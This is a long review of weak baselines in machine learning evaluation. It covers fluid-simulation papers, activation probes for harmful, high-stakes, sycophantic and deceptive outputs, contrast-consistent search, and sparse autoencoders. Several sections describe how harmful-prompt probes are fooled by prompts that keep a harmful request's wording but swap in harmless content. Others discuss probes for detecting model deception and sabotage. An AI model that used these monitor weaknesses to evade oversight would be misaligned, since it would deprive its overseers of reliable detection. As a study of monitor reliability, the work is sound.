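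The evidence that deep learning adds little is stronger for pairs of genes than for single unseen genes, where the result depends on the metric. *Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data*, a review, leaves the question open and recommends choosing metrics to suit the intended application.

### Weak rivals in fluid simulation

Engineers predict the flow of air or water by solving partial differential equations numerically, which can take a long time. A trained network may give an approximate answer much faster, and machine learning papers on fluids usually claim this advantage. *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning* (McGreivy and Hakim, 2024) reviewed 76 papers that claimed to outperform a standard numerical method on such equations. Of these, 60 (79%) had compared their method with a weak baseline.

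Researchers can easily choose a weak baseline by accident, because a numerical solver can trade accuracy for speed. In a typical two-dimensional simulation, doubling the resolution in each direction gives four times as many grid points and often requires twice as many time steps, so the solver does about eight times as much work. If a network is only as accurate as the coarse simulation, timing it against the fine one overstates its speedup by a factor of about eight, or about 64 if the resolution was doubled twice. The right comparison is with the fastest solver that reaches the network's accuracy.

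The 79% is the share of papers with an inadequate comparison, and some of their methods might still outperform the baseline in a fair one. The figure also covers only papers that claimed success. McGreivy and Hakim found evidence that researchers in this field often leave out unfavourable results or do not publish them, so the literature as a whole probably makes these methods look better than they are. In Understanding AI's *I got fooled by AI-for-science hype*, McGreivy recalls that as a doctoral student he tried to build on results he thought were impressive and found that the methods performed much worse than advertised.

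Lack of expertise explains some of these comparisons. *Generative AI in Turbulence* (2026) points out that many authors come from outside fluid dynamics and may not know which numerical methods are the most efficient. Similar failures have appeared within machine learning itself, where lack of expertise is a less plausible explanation. Ellington and colleagues cite a study of recommendation systems in which simpler methods could often outperform six of the seven neural approaches that were reproducible. They also cite a study in which one-layer linear models beat transformers at long-range forecasting on nine datasets.

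### Why papers leave the comparison out

Researchers have little incentive to tune a baseline, because tuning takes time and computing power, and every improvement to the baseline shrinks the gain they can report for their own method. The random search in the architecture experiments came close to DARTS only after Li and Talwalkar had adjusted its settings, which the inventors of a new search method have little reason to do. Similarly, a critic who wants to show that a simple method wins has little reason to tune the deep learning model.

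Others also have little incentive to correct the record. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, describe a researcher who found that a new training algorithm had beaten a widely used one only because its authors had tuned the older one badly. He never documented this outside Twitter, because he thought the research community would not value a paper about it.

Reviewers could demand the missing comparison, but they are unpaid, have only a few weeks, and have more and more to read. Ellington and colleagues report that submissions to ICLR rose from 11,603 in 2025 to 19,525 in 2026. A request for an experiment also may not affect the decision much. Abramovich and Chechik collected ICLR submissions in which a reviewer had suggested a specific missing ablation. Of the 300 in their test set, 31% were accepted, the same as ICLR's overall rate. This is only a correlation, but it gives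 no sign that leaving out an ablation lowers a paper's chance of acceptance.

### Attempts at a remedy

Language models might take over some of the reviewers' work. AblationBench, by Abramovich and Chechik, tests them on two tasks. For 83 published papers, a model read the method description and had to propose the ablations the authors ran. For 350 ICLR submissions, it read the whole paper and had to name the ablations reviewers had found missing. The best system found 38% of these ablations on average across the two tasks.

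That figure comes from models released in 2024, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so it is weak evidence of what current systems can do. It also doesn't count sensible proposals that the authors or reviewers had not thought of. On ten papers, doctoral students found 77% of the authors' ablations, compared with 63% for Claude, and made fewer proposals that matched nothing. The models were better at suggesting removals than modifications such as substitutions. To propose a removal, a model only has to identify an important part, but to propose a substitution it also has to find a sensible replacement.

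Ellington and colleagues' system builds a competing baseline directly, without first proposing one. A run takes 30 minutes on ordinary processors, so authors can try it before they submit a paper, and reviewers can try it when the data are public. Because the baseline replaces the whole model, the comparison cannot show which component is responsible when the published model performs better.

Other remedies provide venues for negative results. The Workshop on Insights from Negative Results in NLP, first held in 2020, publishes language-processing research in which a promising idea failed. Schaeffer and colleagues doubt that small venues are enough, because few people see the work published there. They mention a critique in the online journal *Distill* that has received only 2% as many citations as the paper it criticised.

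One proposal is for the main machine learning conferences to set up a "Refutations and Critiques" track, with peer review and the same prestige as other papers. Researchers whose paper is criticised could take part in the review, to keep it fair. The proposal's examples of work that needed such a track include a privacy paper that won an award in 2022 at ICML, a leading conference. Critics later showed that its method gave no more privacy than a naive baseline. Conferences generally have no procedure for attaching a correction to such a paper, and they cannot make its authors withdraw it.

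A track for critiques would still address problems only after publication. *Common Task Framework For a Critical Evaluation of Scientific Machine Learning Algorithms*, by Wyder, Goldfeder and colleagues, proposes changing the original comparison instead. The framework provides shared datasets and standard metrics for scientific problems, and keeps the test answers hidden. Researchers then cannot pick a metric that suits their method or tune the method on the test set, but someone still has to enter a strong simple baseline.

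## Probes: does the classifier need the model's activations?

A probe predicts a property of a text, such as whether a request is harmful, from a language model's activations on that text. When a probe scores well, researchers often conclude that the model represents the property. A substitution ablation can test this conclusion by giving only the text to a classifier of similar size.

To train a linear probe, researchers run labelled texts through the model, whose weights stay fixed, and record the activations at one layer, often at the last token. In Llama-3.1-8B this gives a vector *h* of 4,096 numbers for each text. The probe then computes

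p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

where *w* holds one weight for each number in *h*, and *b* is a constant. The result lies between 0 and 1 and serves as the probability that the text has the property. Training adjusts *w* and *b* to reduce a penalty, which is −log *p* for texts that have the property and −log(1 − *p*) for the others.

A probe can be accurate for reasons that have little to do with what the model has learned, and each reason has its own control:

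| Rival explanation | Control |
|---|---|
| The probe has memorised labels | Train the same probe on random labels |
| The text gives the label away | Train a word-count classifier on the text |
| Any network would do | Train the same probe on an untrained network's activations |

### Random labels and selectivity

Testing a probe on new texts does not rule out memorisation if the same words appear in the training texts. A probe that labels parts of speech (noun, verb and so on) could identify a word from its activations and output the label that word had in training.

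Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how much a probe can achieve by memorising words' tags. They randomly gave each distinct word one of 45 tags and kept that tag wherever the word occurred. If "run" drew the adverb tag, it counted as an adverb in every sentence. Grammar doesn't help predict these labels, so a probe can predict them only by identifying the word and memorising its tag. They defined selectivity as the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on this control task.

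The activations came from the first layer of ELMo, a 2018 language model that gives each word a vector depending on its context. The table compares a linear probe with small neural networks that have one hidden layer:

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Network, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

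The larger network was only 0.1 points more accurate than the linear probe on real tags, but 21.6 points more accurate on random ones. Its accuracy on real tags is therefore weaker evidence about ELMo, because it could have learned much of the tagging by rote, although its low selectivity does not prove that it did. The linear probe's selectivity does not mean that grammatical information in ELMo accounts for 26 of its 97.2 points, since the two tasks also differ in difficulty.

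Shrinking the hidden layer raised selectivity and barely reduced accuracy, while dropout, the most popular way to limit such probes, did not reliably help. In a second task, the probes had to identify, for each word in a sentence, the word it depends on. The larger network scored 92.3% on this task and 93.0% on a control with arbitrary rules, such as always attaching a given word to the first word of the sentence.

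Accounting for selectivity can also change which layer looks best. Linear probes on ELMo's first layer were slightly more accurate than those on its second (97.2% against 96.6%) but less selective (26.0 against 31.4). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer may simply make it easier to identify each word.

Selectivity is harder to interpret because accuracy on random labels depends on the activations as well as on the probe. The problem arose in *Probing via Prompting* (2022), which tests a method that presents the task to the language model as a prompt. The method reached 74.48% accuracy on random tags, 19.80 points below its accuracy on real ones. By this measure it was the least selective of the probes compared, although the study's other tests had suggested the opposite.

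*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the control task is unlike natural language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, but in the control task it always has the same tag, so the best strategy is to memorise each word's tag. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes a different measure, the number of bits needed to transmit the labels to someone who already has the activations. This measure reflects how hard the labels are to learn as well as the final accuracy.

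The original control task also doesn't carry over directly to labels for whole texts. If no text appears twice, a probe trained on random labels will score about 50% on new texts, however much it memorised. The control has to assign random labels to something that repeats, such as a topic, a template or a position.

*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) tests whether its probes use more than position. The probes predict whether copying an internal state from a model's written reasoning into another run will recover the right answer. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well using position alone. One control shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. A probe that used only position would do equally well on real and shuffled labels, but all 50 probes did better on the real ones, with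 an average AUROC advantage of 0.284 for one model and 0.263 for the other.

### Untrained encoders

Researchers can test whether the model's training matters by training the same probe on an untrained encoder, which has the model's architecture but random weights. Hewitt and Liang cite a 2018 study by Zhang and Bowman that used this control.

An encoder with random weights still produces different activations for different words, so a probe can memorize a tag for each word. Zhang and Bowman found that training the probe on less data helped distinguish trained encoders from random ones, probably because a general rule takes fewer examples to learn than a long list of words. A trained encoder that only matches a random one when the probe has plenty of data may therefore clearly outperform it when data is scarce.

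A trained encoder may be unnecessary even if it beats a random one, because a classifier that uses only word counts could beat both. Comparing a probe that detects harmful prompts with a word-count classifier therefore tests more directly whether the activations are needed.

### Harmful prompts and word counts

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) made this comparison in *False Sense of Security*. For each experiment, they combined a public dataset of harmful prompts with one of harmless prompts and held out 20% for testing. Their probe, a support vector machine (another standard classifier), used the last layer's activations at the last token. It was more than 98% accurate for every combination of model and dataset.

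The simple baseline was Naive Bayes, which counts how often each word or short sequence of words (an n-gram) occurs in harmful and harmless training prompts. It classifies a new prompt by combining the evidence from its n-grams as though they were independent. Its accuracy ranged from 0.84 to 1.00 and was mostly above 0.95.

The probes did have an advantage, since a classifier that is 95% accurate makes at least two and a half times as many mistakes as one that is 98% accurate. But counting words nearly solves these tests, so a high score on them is poor evidence that a probe recognises harm rather than vocabulary.

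Wang and colleagues then tested probes from seven models on unseen datasets. They trained each probe on harmless prompts from Alpaca, a collection of instructions, and harmful prompts from either BeaverTailsEval or ForbiddenQuestions. The probes correctly classified 79.2% to 95.2% of the harmless prompts in Dolly, but only 0.0% to 30.5% of the harmful ones in HarmBench and 0.4% to 43.4% of those in AdvBench.

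Each unseen dataset contains only one class, so none of these figures is enough on its own to judge a probe. A classifier that called everything harmless would score 100% on Dolly and 0% on the other two. Subtracting the false-alarm rate from the hit rate is more informative, as it was for Finley's tornadoes. The Llama-3.1-8B probe trained with ForbiddenQuestions flagged 7.5% of the harmful prompts in HarmBench and 5.8% of the harmless ones in Dolly, which gives a Peirce score of 0.017. In 14 of the 28 such comparisons (seven models, two training sets and two harmful test sets), the probe flagged harmful prompts less often than harmless ones.

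One possible cause is that the probes learned the difference between commands and questions. Alpaca, HarmBench and AdvBench consist mostly of commands, while ForbiddenQuestions contains questions. A different alarm threshold might also have improved the results, but Wang and colleagues did not report AUROC for these tests.

They also reported Naive Bayes results only on prompts from the same datasets as its training data. This leaves a gap in their argument that the probes rely on similar surface patterns, because two classifiers can both score near 100% for different reasons. The probes generalised badly to unseen datasets, but the experiment doesn't show how Naive Bayes compares there. If it had done better than the probes, the activations would have been a handicap. If it had done worse, the probes would have learned something beyond word counts, even though they were still poor detectors.

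### Swapping the harmful content

A further experiment gives more direct evidence about what the probes detect. Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o replace the harmful content of each prompt while keeping its grammar and length, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The correct label for the new prompts is harmless. The probes were right about only 8.0% to 37.0% of them, which means that they classed 63% to 92% of these harmless prompts as harmful. (One caption in the paper says that accuracy stayed high, but this conflicts with its figures and with the explanation in the text.)

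The form of a prompt alone therefore often triggered the probe. Some of the substitutes were odd because the instructions asked for words that resembled the originals. One suggested replacement for "launder money" was "lauder clothes". Naive Bayes was not tested this way either, and it might have done better than the probes because the swap removes many of the words associated with harm.

Wang and colleagues then had GPT-4o reword the harmless versions, and accuracy recovered to between 82.7% and 100%. They concluded that the probes had depended on the original phrasing. But the probes also classed most harmful prompts from unfamiliar datasets as harmless, so they may treat any unfamiliar wording as harmless. Rewording the harmful originals in the same way would have distinguished the two explanations. If the probes had classed those as harmless too, the recovery would be weak evidence that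 they can recognise harmless content.

The probes were also sensitive to individual words. They gave false alarms on 40% to 80% of harmless questions with alarming vocabulary, such as how to kill a Python process.

Wang and colleagues compared probes on different layers, though they did not test an untrained encoder. Probes on the first layer, where the model has done little processing, were 94.2% to 97.9% accurate on familiar data and caught 23.3% to 32.5% of the harmful prompts in AdvBench. Probes on the last layer were 99.5% or 99.6% accurate on familiar data and caught 34.2% to 43.4% of the AdvBench prompts. The first layer was therefore enough for most of the accuracy on familiar data, although later processing improved both results somewhat.

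When asked directly whether prompts were harmful, three of the models classified 96.5% to 100% of the prompts in four datasets correctly. The probes therefore did not fail because the models were generally unable to distinguish harmful prompts from harmless ones. However, asking the question changes how a model processes the prompt, so the result does not prove that the information was already present in the activations given to the probe.

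### A probe that beat word counts

*Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar et al., 2025) reports the opposite result for a related task. The researchers trained probes to detect conversations in which a mistake could cause significant harm, such as requests for medical or investment advice. They used about 8,000 training examples written by GPT-4o and tested the probes on six outside datasets, including medical dialogues, social media posts and transcripts of AI systems using software tools.

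The main probe, an attention probe, read the activations of Llama-3.3-70B at every token. It learned one vector to weight each token and another to score how high the stakes were at that token. Its average AUROC was 0.916 on the outside datasets and above 0.99 on new examples from GPT-4o.

The word-count baseline was a support vector machine trained on the same examples as the probe. Its inputs were TF-IDF scores, which are word counts weighted so that words occurring in many texts count less. McKenzie and colleagues tried several versions, including plain word counts and logistic regression, and kept the best. That version did significantly worse than the attention probe on the outside datasets.

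The researchers had designed the training data so that particular words would be less useful for identifying the stakes. When they just asked GPT-4o for examples, it relied too much on such words to signal the stakes. So they had it write pairs of high-stakes and low-stakes messages that were as similar as possible, and asked for the same tone, language and approximate length in both. They also removed examples dominated by telltale words such as "minor" or "trivial".

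Even so, a bag-of-words classifier, which uses only word counts, was 88.9% accurate on the training data. "Crisis" and "emergency" were still associated with high stakes, and "delightful" and "whiskers" with low stakes. These associations were much less useful on the outside datasets. Testing word counts only on data like the training set might have made the probe seem hardly necessary.

### Why the two studies disagree

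The studies differ in several ways that could affect how a probe compares with word counts:

| | Wang and colleagues | McKenzie and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Property | Harmful request | High-stakes conversation |
| Training classes | From different datasets | Written in similar pairs |
| Word counts tested on | Familiar datasets | Unseen datasets |
| Unseen test sets | One class each | Both classes, in equal numbers |
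| Tokens read by the probe | Last one | All |
| Measure | Accuracy at one threshold | AUROC |

The most important difference is probably where the training classes came from. Wang and colleagues took harmful prompts from one dataset and harmless prompts from another. A probe could therefore predict the label from any regular difference between the datasets, such as how requests were phrased, without learning about harm. In McKenzie and colleagues' data, both members of each pair came from the same process, which removed many of these shortcuts and left the stakes as the main difference.

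Each of McKenzie and colleagues' outside test datasets also contained equal numbers of high-stakes and low-stakes examples, so recognising the source of a text could not reveal its label. The datasets' average text lengths ranged from 23 to 804 tokens, compared with 99 for the synthetic training examples, and their vocabulary was quite different. A classifier that had learned the vocabulary of the training set would therefore perform poorly on them.

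The type of probe may also have contributed. Wang and colleagues' standard probe read only the last token, and probes of that kind did consistently poorly in McKenzie and colleagues' experiments. The best probes in those experiments combined information from the whole conversation.

The studies changed all these things at once, so their results do not show how much each one matters. A useful experiment would be to train probes and word counters on closely matched pairs of harmful and harmless prompts, then test them on unseen datasets that contain both classes.

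McKenzie and colleagues' probe also responded to surface cues. It classified a harmless message about leaving through "emergency exit doors" as high-stakes, but not after the researchers removed the word "emergency". *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (He, Sel and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar fault in probes that detect requests about chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. Technical terms in harmless conversations caused false alarms, even when the training data included plenty of harmless text on the same subjects.

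He and colleagues attribute this partly to how such probes combine evidence, which allows a few high-scoring tokens to determine the result. Their alternative raises an alarm only when several stretches of text support it. They also report an AUROC of nearly 0.99 for probes trained on the original models and applied to models fine-tuned to communicate in character-level ciphers. A word counter trained on ordinary English would find few familiar words in such text, so this suggests that the activations can carry information about harm that does not depend on its usual vocabulary.

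McKenzie and colleagues' results also show that a probe can beat word counts even when the task does not require the monitored model's activations. A separate 8-billion-parameter model, fine-tuned to classify the text, tended to score higher on AUROC than the probe, as did two larger models that were prompted to assess the stakes. The task seems to require a capable language model, but not necessarily the monitored one. The probe's practical advantage is that it reuses activations the monitored model has already computed.

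### Deception, sycophancy and text-only baselines

Text baselines are especially important for probes that look for deception or other hidden states, because these probes are meant to find something the text may not reveal. Recent studies differ widely in how much their word counters alone could detect.

Sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, left clear traces in the wording of replies. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) reports these AUROCs for a TF-IDF classifier that read the models' responses:

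| Model | Factual questions | Opinion questions | Probe's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.97 | 0.91 | 0.01 to 0.03 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.88 | 0.84 | 0.03 to 0.08 |

The probe's AUROC of 0.98 on Gemma is less impressive because the word counter came close to it. The study concludes that activations hold at least a little extra information, particularly in Llama. Advantages this small need uncertainty intervals, and a more capable text classifier might remove them.

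The gap was larger for sentiment. In *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026), a probe carried over from another model reached an AUROC of 0.97, compared with 0.83 for TF-IDF. The study's explanation is that sentiment often depends on how words combine. For example, "not bad" is positive, even though its words are negative on their own.

The same study also shows that the amount of training data can change the comparison. Its TF-IDF classifier for toxic language had an AUROC of 0.836 with 500 labelled examples and 0.904 with about 5,000. Small training sets favour the probe because it benefits from the model's pretraining, whereas word-count classifiers start without any knowledge of language. This advantage is useful when labels are scarce, but it doesn't show that the text lacks the information needed for classification.

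A probe and its text baseline also need access to the same text. *Why2Speak* (2026) tests whether activations reveal a model's decision to intervene. Before the model reasoned, the probes did only slightly better than TF-IDF on the prompt. After it reasoned, they did much better. *Why2Speak* takes this as evidence that the decision forms during reasoning. That is plausible, but TF-IDF had only the prompt, while the activations could reflect everything the model had written since. Giving TF-IDF the reasoning as well would show whether the model had already stated its decision there.

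*The Point of No Return* (2026) comes closer to this design. It tries to predict the point in a model's written reasoning where the model commits to deception. One TF-IDF classifier used only the latest sentence, and another used all the reasoning up to that point. Both performed near chance, while activations gave a useful signal. Unequal access to the text cannot explain this gap, so it is better evidence for the probe than the sycophancy results are. The comparison still leaves open whether a language model given the same reasoning could make the prediction.

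*Telling FIBS* (2026) compares probes for sabotage and deception with the model's own answers. It asks the model a question such as "Did you respond truthfully?" and measures how much more probable an admission is than a denial. A probe that beats this baseline can detect something the model does not readily admit, but the deception might still have been detectable from the original text.

Whether a probe needs a text baseline also depends on the claim. In *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, Tyagi and Heimersheim (2025) tested how well probes learn from one to ten examples of the class they are meant to detect. Their main results compare probes with each other, including some that read sparse autoencoder features, and show that adding many negative examples usually helped. One task was spam detection on the Enron-Spam dataset, which comes from a 2006 study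 of Naive Bayes spam filters. The comparison supports their advice on training probes, but showing that activations are the better choice for spam would require testing a word-count classifier with the same few examples.

### Contrast-consistent search

All these probes learn from labels, so they can pick up any difference between the labelled classes. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, tried to find what a model represents as true without using labels. They wanted this to work even when the model's output is false, which could happen if it had learned to imitate human mistakes or to produce text that human raters score highly. Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), looks for a direction in the activations that has the logical properties of truth.

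CCS turns each yes-or-no question into a contrast pair, one version answered "Yes" and the other "No", and records the model's activations for both. It then subtracts the average activation of the "Yes" versions from each "Yes" version, and does the same for the "No" versions. This is meant to remove the difference between the two words and leave the difference between true and false.

A linear probe then gives each version a probability of being true, *p*⁺ for "Yes" and *p*⁻ for "No". Training minimises the average of

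loss = (*p*⁺ − (1 − *p*⁻))² + min(*p*⁺, *p*⁻)²

The first term penalizes probabilities that don't add up to 1, because exactly one answer should be true. A probe that always outputs 0.5 would satisfy this term, so the second term pushes the smaller probability toward zero. For example, 0.9 and 0.2 give a loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, while 0.5 and 0.5 give 0 + 0.25 = 0.25.

CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy over five models and ten datasets. Asking the models directly gave 67.2%, after an adjustment for any bias towards one answer. Logistic regression with labels reached 83.7%, so CCS left much of the available information unused. The CCS loss does not determine which end of the direction means "true", so Burns and colleagues chose whichever orientation scored higher on the test set. This slightly raises the trivial baseline. A coin toss scored this way on 400 questions would average about 52%.

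The most striking result came from UnifiedQA, a question-answering model. When the researchers put wrongly answered questions before the real one, the accuracy of direct questioning fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while that of CCS rose from 82.1% to 83.8%. As they had hoped, the probe stayed accurate while the model's output became less so. But the misleading examples had little effect on most of the other models, so there was little to correct.

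Farquhar and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that arbitrary features can satisfy the consistency conditions, although Burns and colleagues had argued that few features besides truth would. A probe can track any property of a question, such as whether it mentions an animal, by outputting 1 for "Yes" and 0 for "No" when the question has that property, and the reverse when it does not. The two outputs always add up to 1 and one of them is always 0, so the loss is exactly zero, even though the outputs don't depend on which answer is correct.

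The loss therefore cannot single out truth. Farquhar and colleagues concluded from their experiments that methods like CCS find the most prominent feature in the activations, whether or not it represents knowledge.

Burns and colleagues reported that they could often tell true answers from false ones with a simpler method, which takes the top principal component of slightly modified activations. This is the direction along which the activations vary most, and finding it requires no consistency loss. The method is in effect a substitution ablation, since it keeps the contrast pairs but replaces the specially designed training objective with a standard calculation. Its success suggests that much of the original method's performance comes from the pairs, which make the difference between true and false answers stand out. A 2023 analysis cited by Farquhar and colleagues states the same conclusion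 in its title, *Contrast pairs drive the empirical performance of contrast consistent search*.

CCS was still accurate on many of the original datasets, where the prominent feature helped to predict the right answer and the probe found it without labels. But it may not find knowledge on a new dataset, where another feature may be more prominent. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) explains that the subtraction step removes the most prominent feature of the pairs, the average difference between "Yes" and "No", but the next most prominent one need not be knowledge. To tell which feature CCS has found, researchers still need some questions whose answers they know.

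## Sparse autoencoders compared with random features

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that learns to rewrite a language model's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Unlike most probes, it needs no labelled examples and no property chosen in advance. Researchers look at which texts activate each direction and name it accordingly, for example "legal terminology". They hope these directions, called features, are the concepts the model itself uses.

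If that is right, a trained SAE should do much better than one with random parts, and SAEs should find much better features in a trained language model than in a random network. Recent experiments have tested both predictions, and on several standard scores the differences were small.

### What an SAE computes

A single neuron in a language model often responds to several unrelated concepts. According to the superposition hypothesis, this happens because the model represents more concepts than it has dimensions. It gives each concept its own direction and uses only a few at a time. An SAE tries to recover these directions. Its encoder takes an activation vector *x* and computes how strongly each feature is present:

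*z* = *f*(*Ex* + *b*)

Training sets the matrix *E* and the vector *b*, and the function *f* turns most entries of *z* into zeros. A ReLU SAE removes negative values. A TopK SAE keeps the *k* largest entries for each input, BatchTopK keeps the largest across a whole batch of inputs, and JumpReLU keeps those above a threshold that it learns for each feature. The decoder then rebuilds the activations:

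*x̂* = *Dz* + *c*

Each column of *D* is the direction of one feature. Training reduces the average of

loss = ‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + λ(*z*₁ + *z*₂ + … + *z*ₘ)

The first term penalizes reconstruction errors, and the second penalizes using many features at once. TopK and BatchTopK limit the number of active features directly, so they don't need the second term.

Nobody knows the true features of a language model, so researchers judge SAEs indirectly. Explained variance measures how well the SAE reconstructs the activations, with 1 for a perfect reconstruction and 0 for one no better than always predicting the average. In automated interpretability, a language model reads texts that activate a feature and describes the feature. A language model then uses only that description to predict where else the feature will be active. Accurate predictions suggest that the feature has one recognisable meaning.

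### SAEs trained on random transformers

*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) compared SAEs trained on the Pythia language models (70 million to 6.9 billion parameters) with SAEs trained on random versions of the same models. One version was the model before training. Another had every weight replaced with random numbers of the same mean and variance as the trained weights. A third was the same, except that it kept the trained embeddings, the vectors that represent each token at the input.

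In a negative control, the trained model received fresh random noise in place of each token's embedding, so its input was different each time the same word appeared.

The researchers scored 100 features per SAE by marking words in a text and asking Llama-3.1-70B whether the marks fitted each feature's description. The AUROC for the noise control was close to 0.5, so the score could detect features that had no consistent meaning. But on the largest model, SAEs trained on random transformers scored about as well as those trained on the trained transformer. The random versions did relatively worse on the smallest models, which fits earlier work in which such scores distinguished a trained one-layer transformer from a random one.

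Examples of the features suggest why the scores were so close. One feature from an untrained model responded to the word "papers", and one from a model with random weights responded to "small". Random weights preserve much of the structure of their input, so a word still produces recognisable activations wherever it appears. A feature that responds to a single word is easy to describe and gets a high score.

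Heap and colleagues therefore also used entropy to measure how many different tokens activated each feature. Entropy is low when one token accounts for nearly all of a feature's activity and high when many tokens share it. In trained models, entropy rose in later layers, where researchers expect more abstract features, while in random models it tended to stay low. Only the trained transformer had features that responded to many different tokens and still matched their descriptions. Heap and colleagues call this analysis preliminary, and entropy does not measure abstractness directly, but the analysis showed a difference that the average interpretability score did not.

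The interpretability score was also insensitive to the quality of the SAE. On Pythia-1b, the standard SAE had 64 times as many features as the activations had dimensions, with 32 active at a time. An SAE with only twice as many features as dimensions, and four active at a time, reconstructed the activations clearly worse but had similar interpretability scores.

### SAEs with frozen random parts

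In those experiments the SAE itself was always fully trained. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, left the language model alone and randomised parts of the SAE. They used three baselines:

- The frozen decoder keeps the directions in *D* at random values while the encoder trains.
- The frozen encoder keeps *E* at random values, so training can adjust only the activation thresholds and the decoder.
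- The soft-frozen decoder lets each direction move during training, but its cosine with its random starting value must stay at 0.8 or above. A cosine of 1 means that two vectors point the same way, and 0 means that they are perpendicular.

The main experiments used layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, whose activations have 2,304 dimensions. Each SAE had 73,728 features, and about 160 were active at a time in the comparisons below. All versions had the same training data and settings.

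Besides explained variance, the researchers compared three scores, including interpretability and sparse probing. To measure interpretability, they gave GPT-4o-mini a description of a feature and tested how accurately it could separate 50 texts that activated the feature from 50 that did not. For sparse probing, they selected the one feature most associated with a concept, such as a text's language or sentiment, and trained a classifier on that feature alone. Guessing would score 0.5 on both.

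Causal editing replaced some of the feature values for one word with those for another. For example, an edit might use values from "Tokyo" to make the model place Paris in Japan while still giving French as the language spoken there. The score averages how often the intended fact changes and how often the other facts stay the same.

Korznikov and colleagues report that their baselines match fully trained SAEs, with 0.87 against 0.90 for interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 for sparse probing and 0.73 against 0.72 for causal editing. The soft-frozen decoder produced the interpretability and editing figures, and the frozen decoder produced the probing figure. The other scores for the BatchTopK SAE show that no single baseline matched it throughout:

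| Version | Explained variance | Sparse probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder, directions matched to activations | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen decoder, uniformly random directions | 0.43 | 0.67 | 0.56 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Choosing the best baseline for each score is reasonable for testing whether that score can certify an SAE, but it does not show that any one partly random SAE is as good as a trained one.

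The frozen decoder is also a weak test for sparse probing, because the classifier uses the encoder's output and this version's encoder trains normally. For its headline score of 0.69, the researchers drew the directions from a distribution with the same covariance as real activations, so even the frozen part contained some information from the data. The frozen encoder, which is a better test, scored 0.64. That is 0.14 above guessing, nearly two-thirds of the trained SAE's improvement of 0.22. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that with so many random features to choose from, some will match a concept by chance.

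For causal editing, the trivial baseline is an edit that does nothing. It never changes the intended fact and always preserves the others, so it should score about 0.5 by definition. The trained SAE scored 0.22 above that baseline, the frozen encoder 0.14 above it, and the two frozen decoders only about 0.06 above it. At the other two sites tested, a later layer of Gemma-2-2B and a layer of Llama-3-8B, trained SAEs scored only 0.51 to 0.53 and the frozen versions 0.48 to 0.52. Little can be concluded from the near-tie at these sites, because the trained SAEs themselves barely improved on doing nothing.

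The significance tests are further evidence that "match" is too strong a word. Korznikov and colleagues trained each version from three random seeds and made 30 comparisons per measure, covering five frozen versions, two types of SAE and three sites. The trained SAE was significantly better in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of sparse probing and 20 of causal editing. These counts somewhat exaggerate its advantage, because they include the weaker ways of choosing random values and one frozen decoder that failed, with an explained variance of 0.

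The main difference in sparse probing between the trained SAE and the frozen decoder was not significant, but three seeds are too few to show that they perform equally well. The published standard deviations imply a 90% interval from 0.01 in favor of the frozen decoder to 0.07 in favor of the trained SAE. An advantage of 0.07 would be almost a third of the trained SAE's gain over guessing.

### How random is the soft-frozen decoder?

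Two of the three headline figures come from the soft-frozen decoder, so it matters how much this baseline can learn. If a direction moves as far from its start as the limit allows, the result is

*d* = 0.8*d*₀ + 0.6*u*

where *d*₀ is the random starting direction and *u* is a perpendicular direction that training can choose freely. Both have length 1, and the coefficient 0.6 follows because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. Training can therefore determine up to 36% of the vector's squared length.

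That is a great deal in a space with 2,304 dimensions. The cosine between two random directions in *n* dimensions averages zero and typically has a size of about 1/√*n*, which here is 1/48, or 0.02. Suppose that training turns a random direction towards some useful target as far as the limit allows. Its cosine with the target rises from about 0.02 to

0.8 × 0.02 + 0.6 × 1 ≈ 0.62

which is about 30 times as large. The encoder, meanwhile, can train without any limit. The soft-frozen SAE is therefore still substantially trained, and its scores are not those of a random dictionary.

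Korznikov and colleagues defend the baseline with a different calculation. They show that the probability of an arbitrary feature having a cosine of 0.8 or more with any of the 73,728 starting directions is below 10⁻³¹⁵. They conclude that the soft-frozen decoder can hardly align with meaningful features, so its good scores must come from small adjustments to nearly random directions. The calculation is sound for close matches. But a direction that cannot reach a feature can still move most of the way towards it, and a cosine of 0.62 with the feature may be enough to make an edit work.

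Tighter limits give some idea of how much the movement matters. With a minimum cosine of 0.95, training controls only about 10% of a vector's squared length, yet the editing score was 0.68, compared with 0.56 when the directions were completely frozen. A modest amount of learning in the decoder thus accounted for more than half of the trained SAE's gain over an edit that does nothing. Sparse probing scores did not show this pattern: they were 0.64 with the limit at 0.95 and 0.67 with frozen directions.

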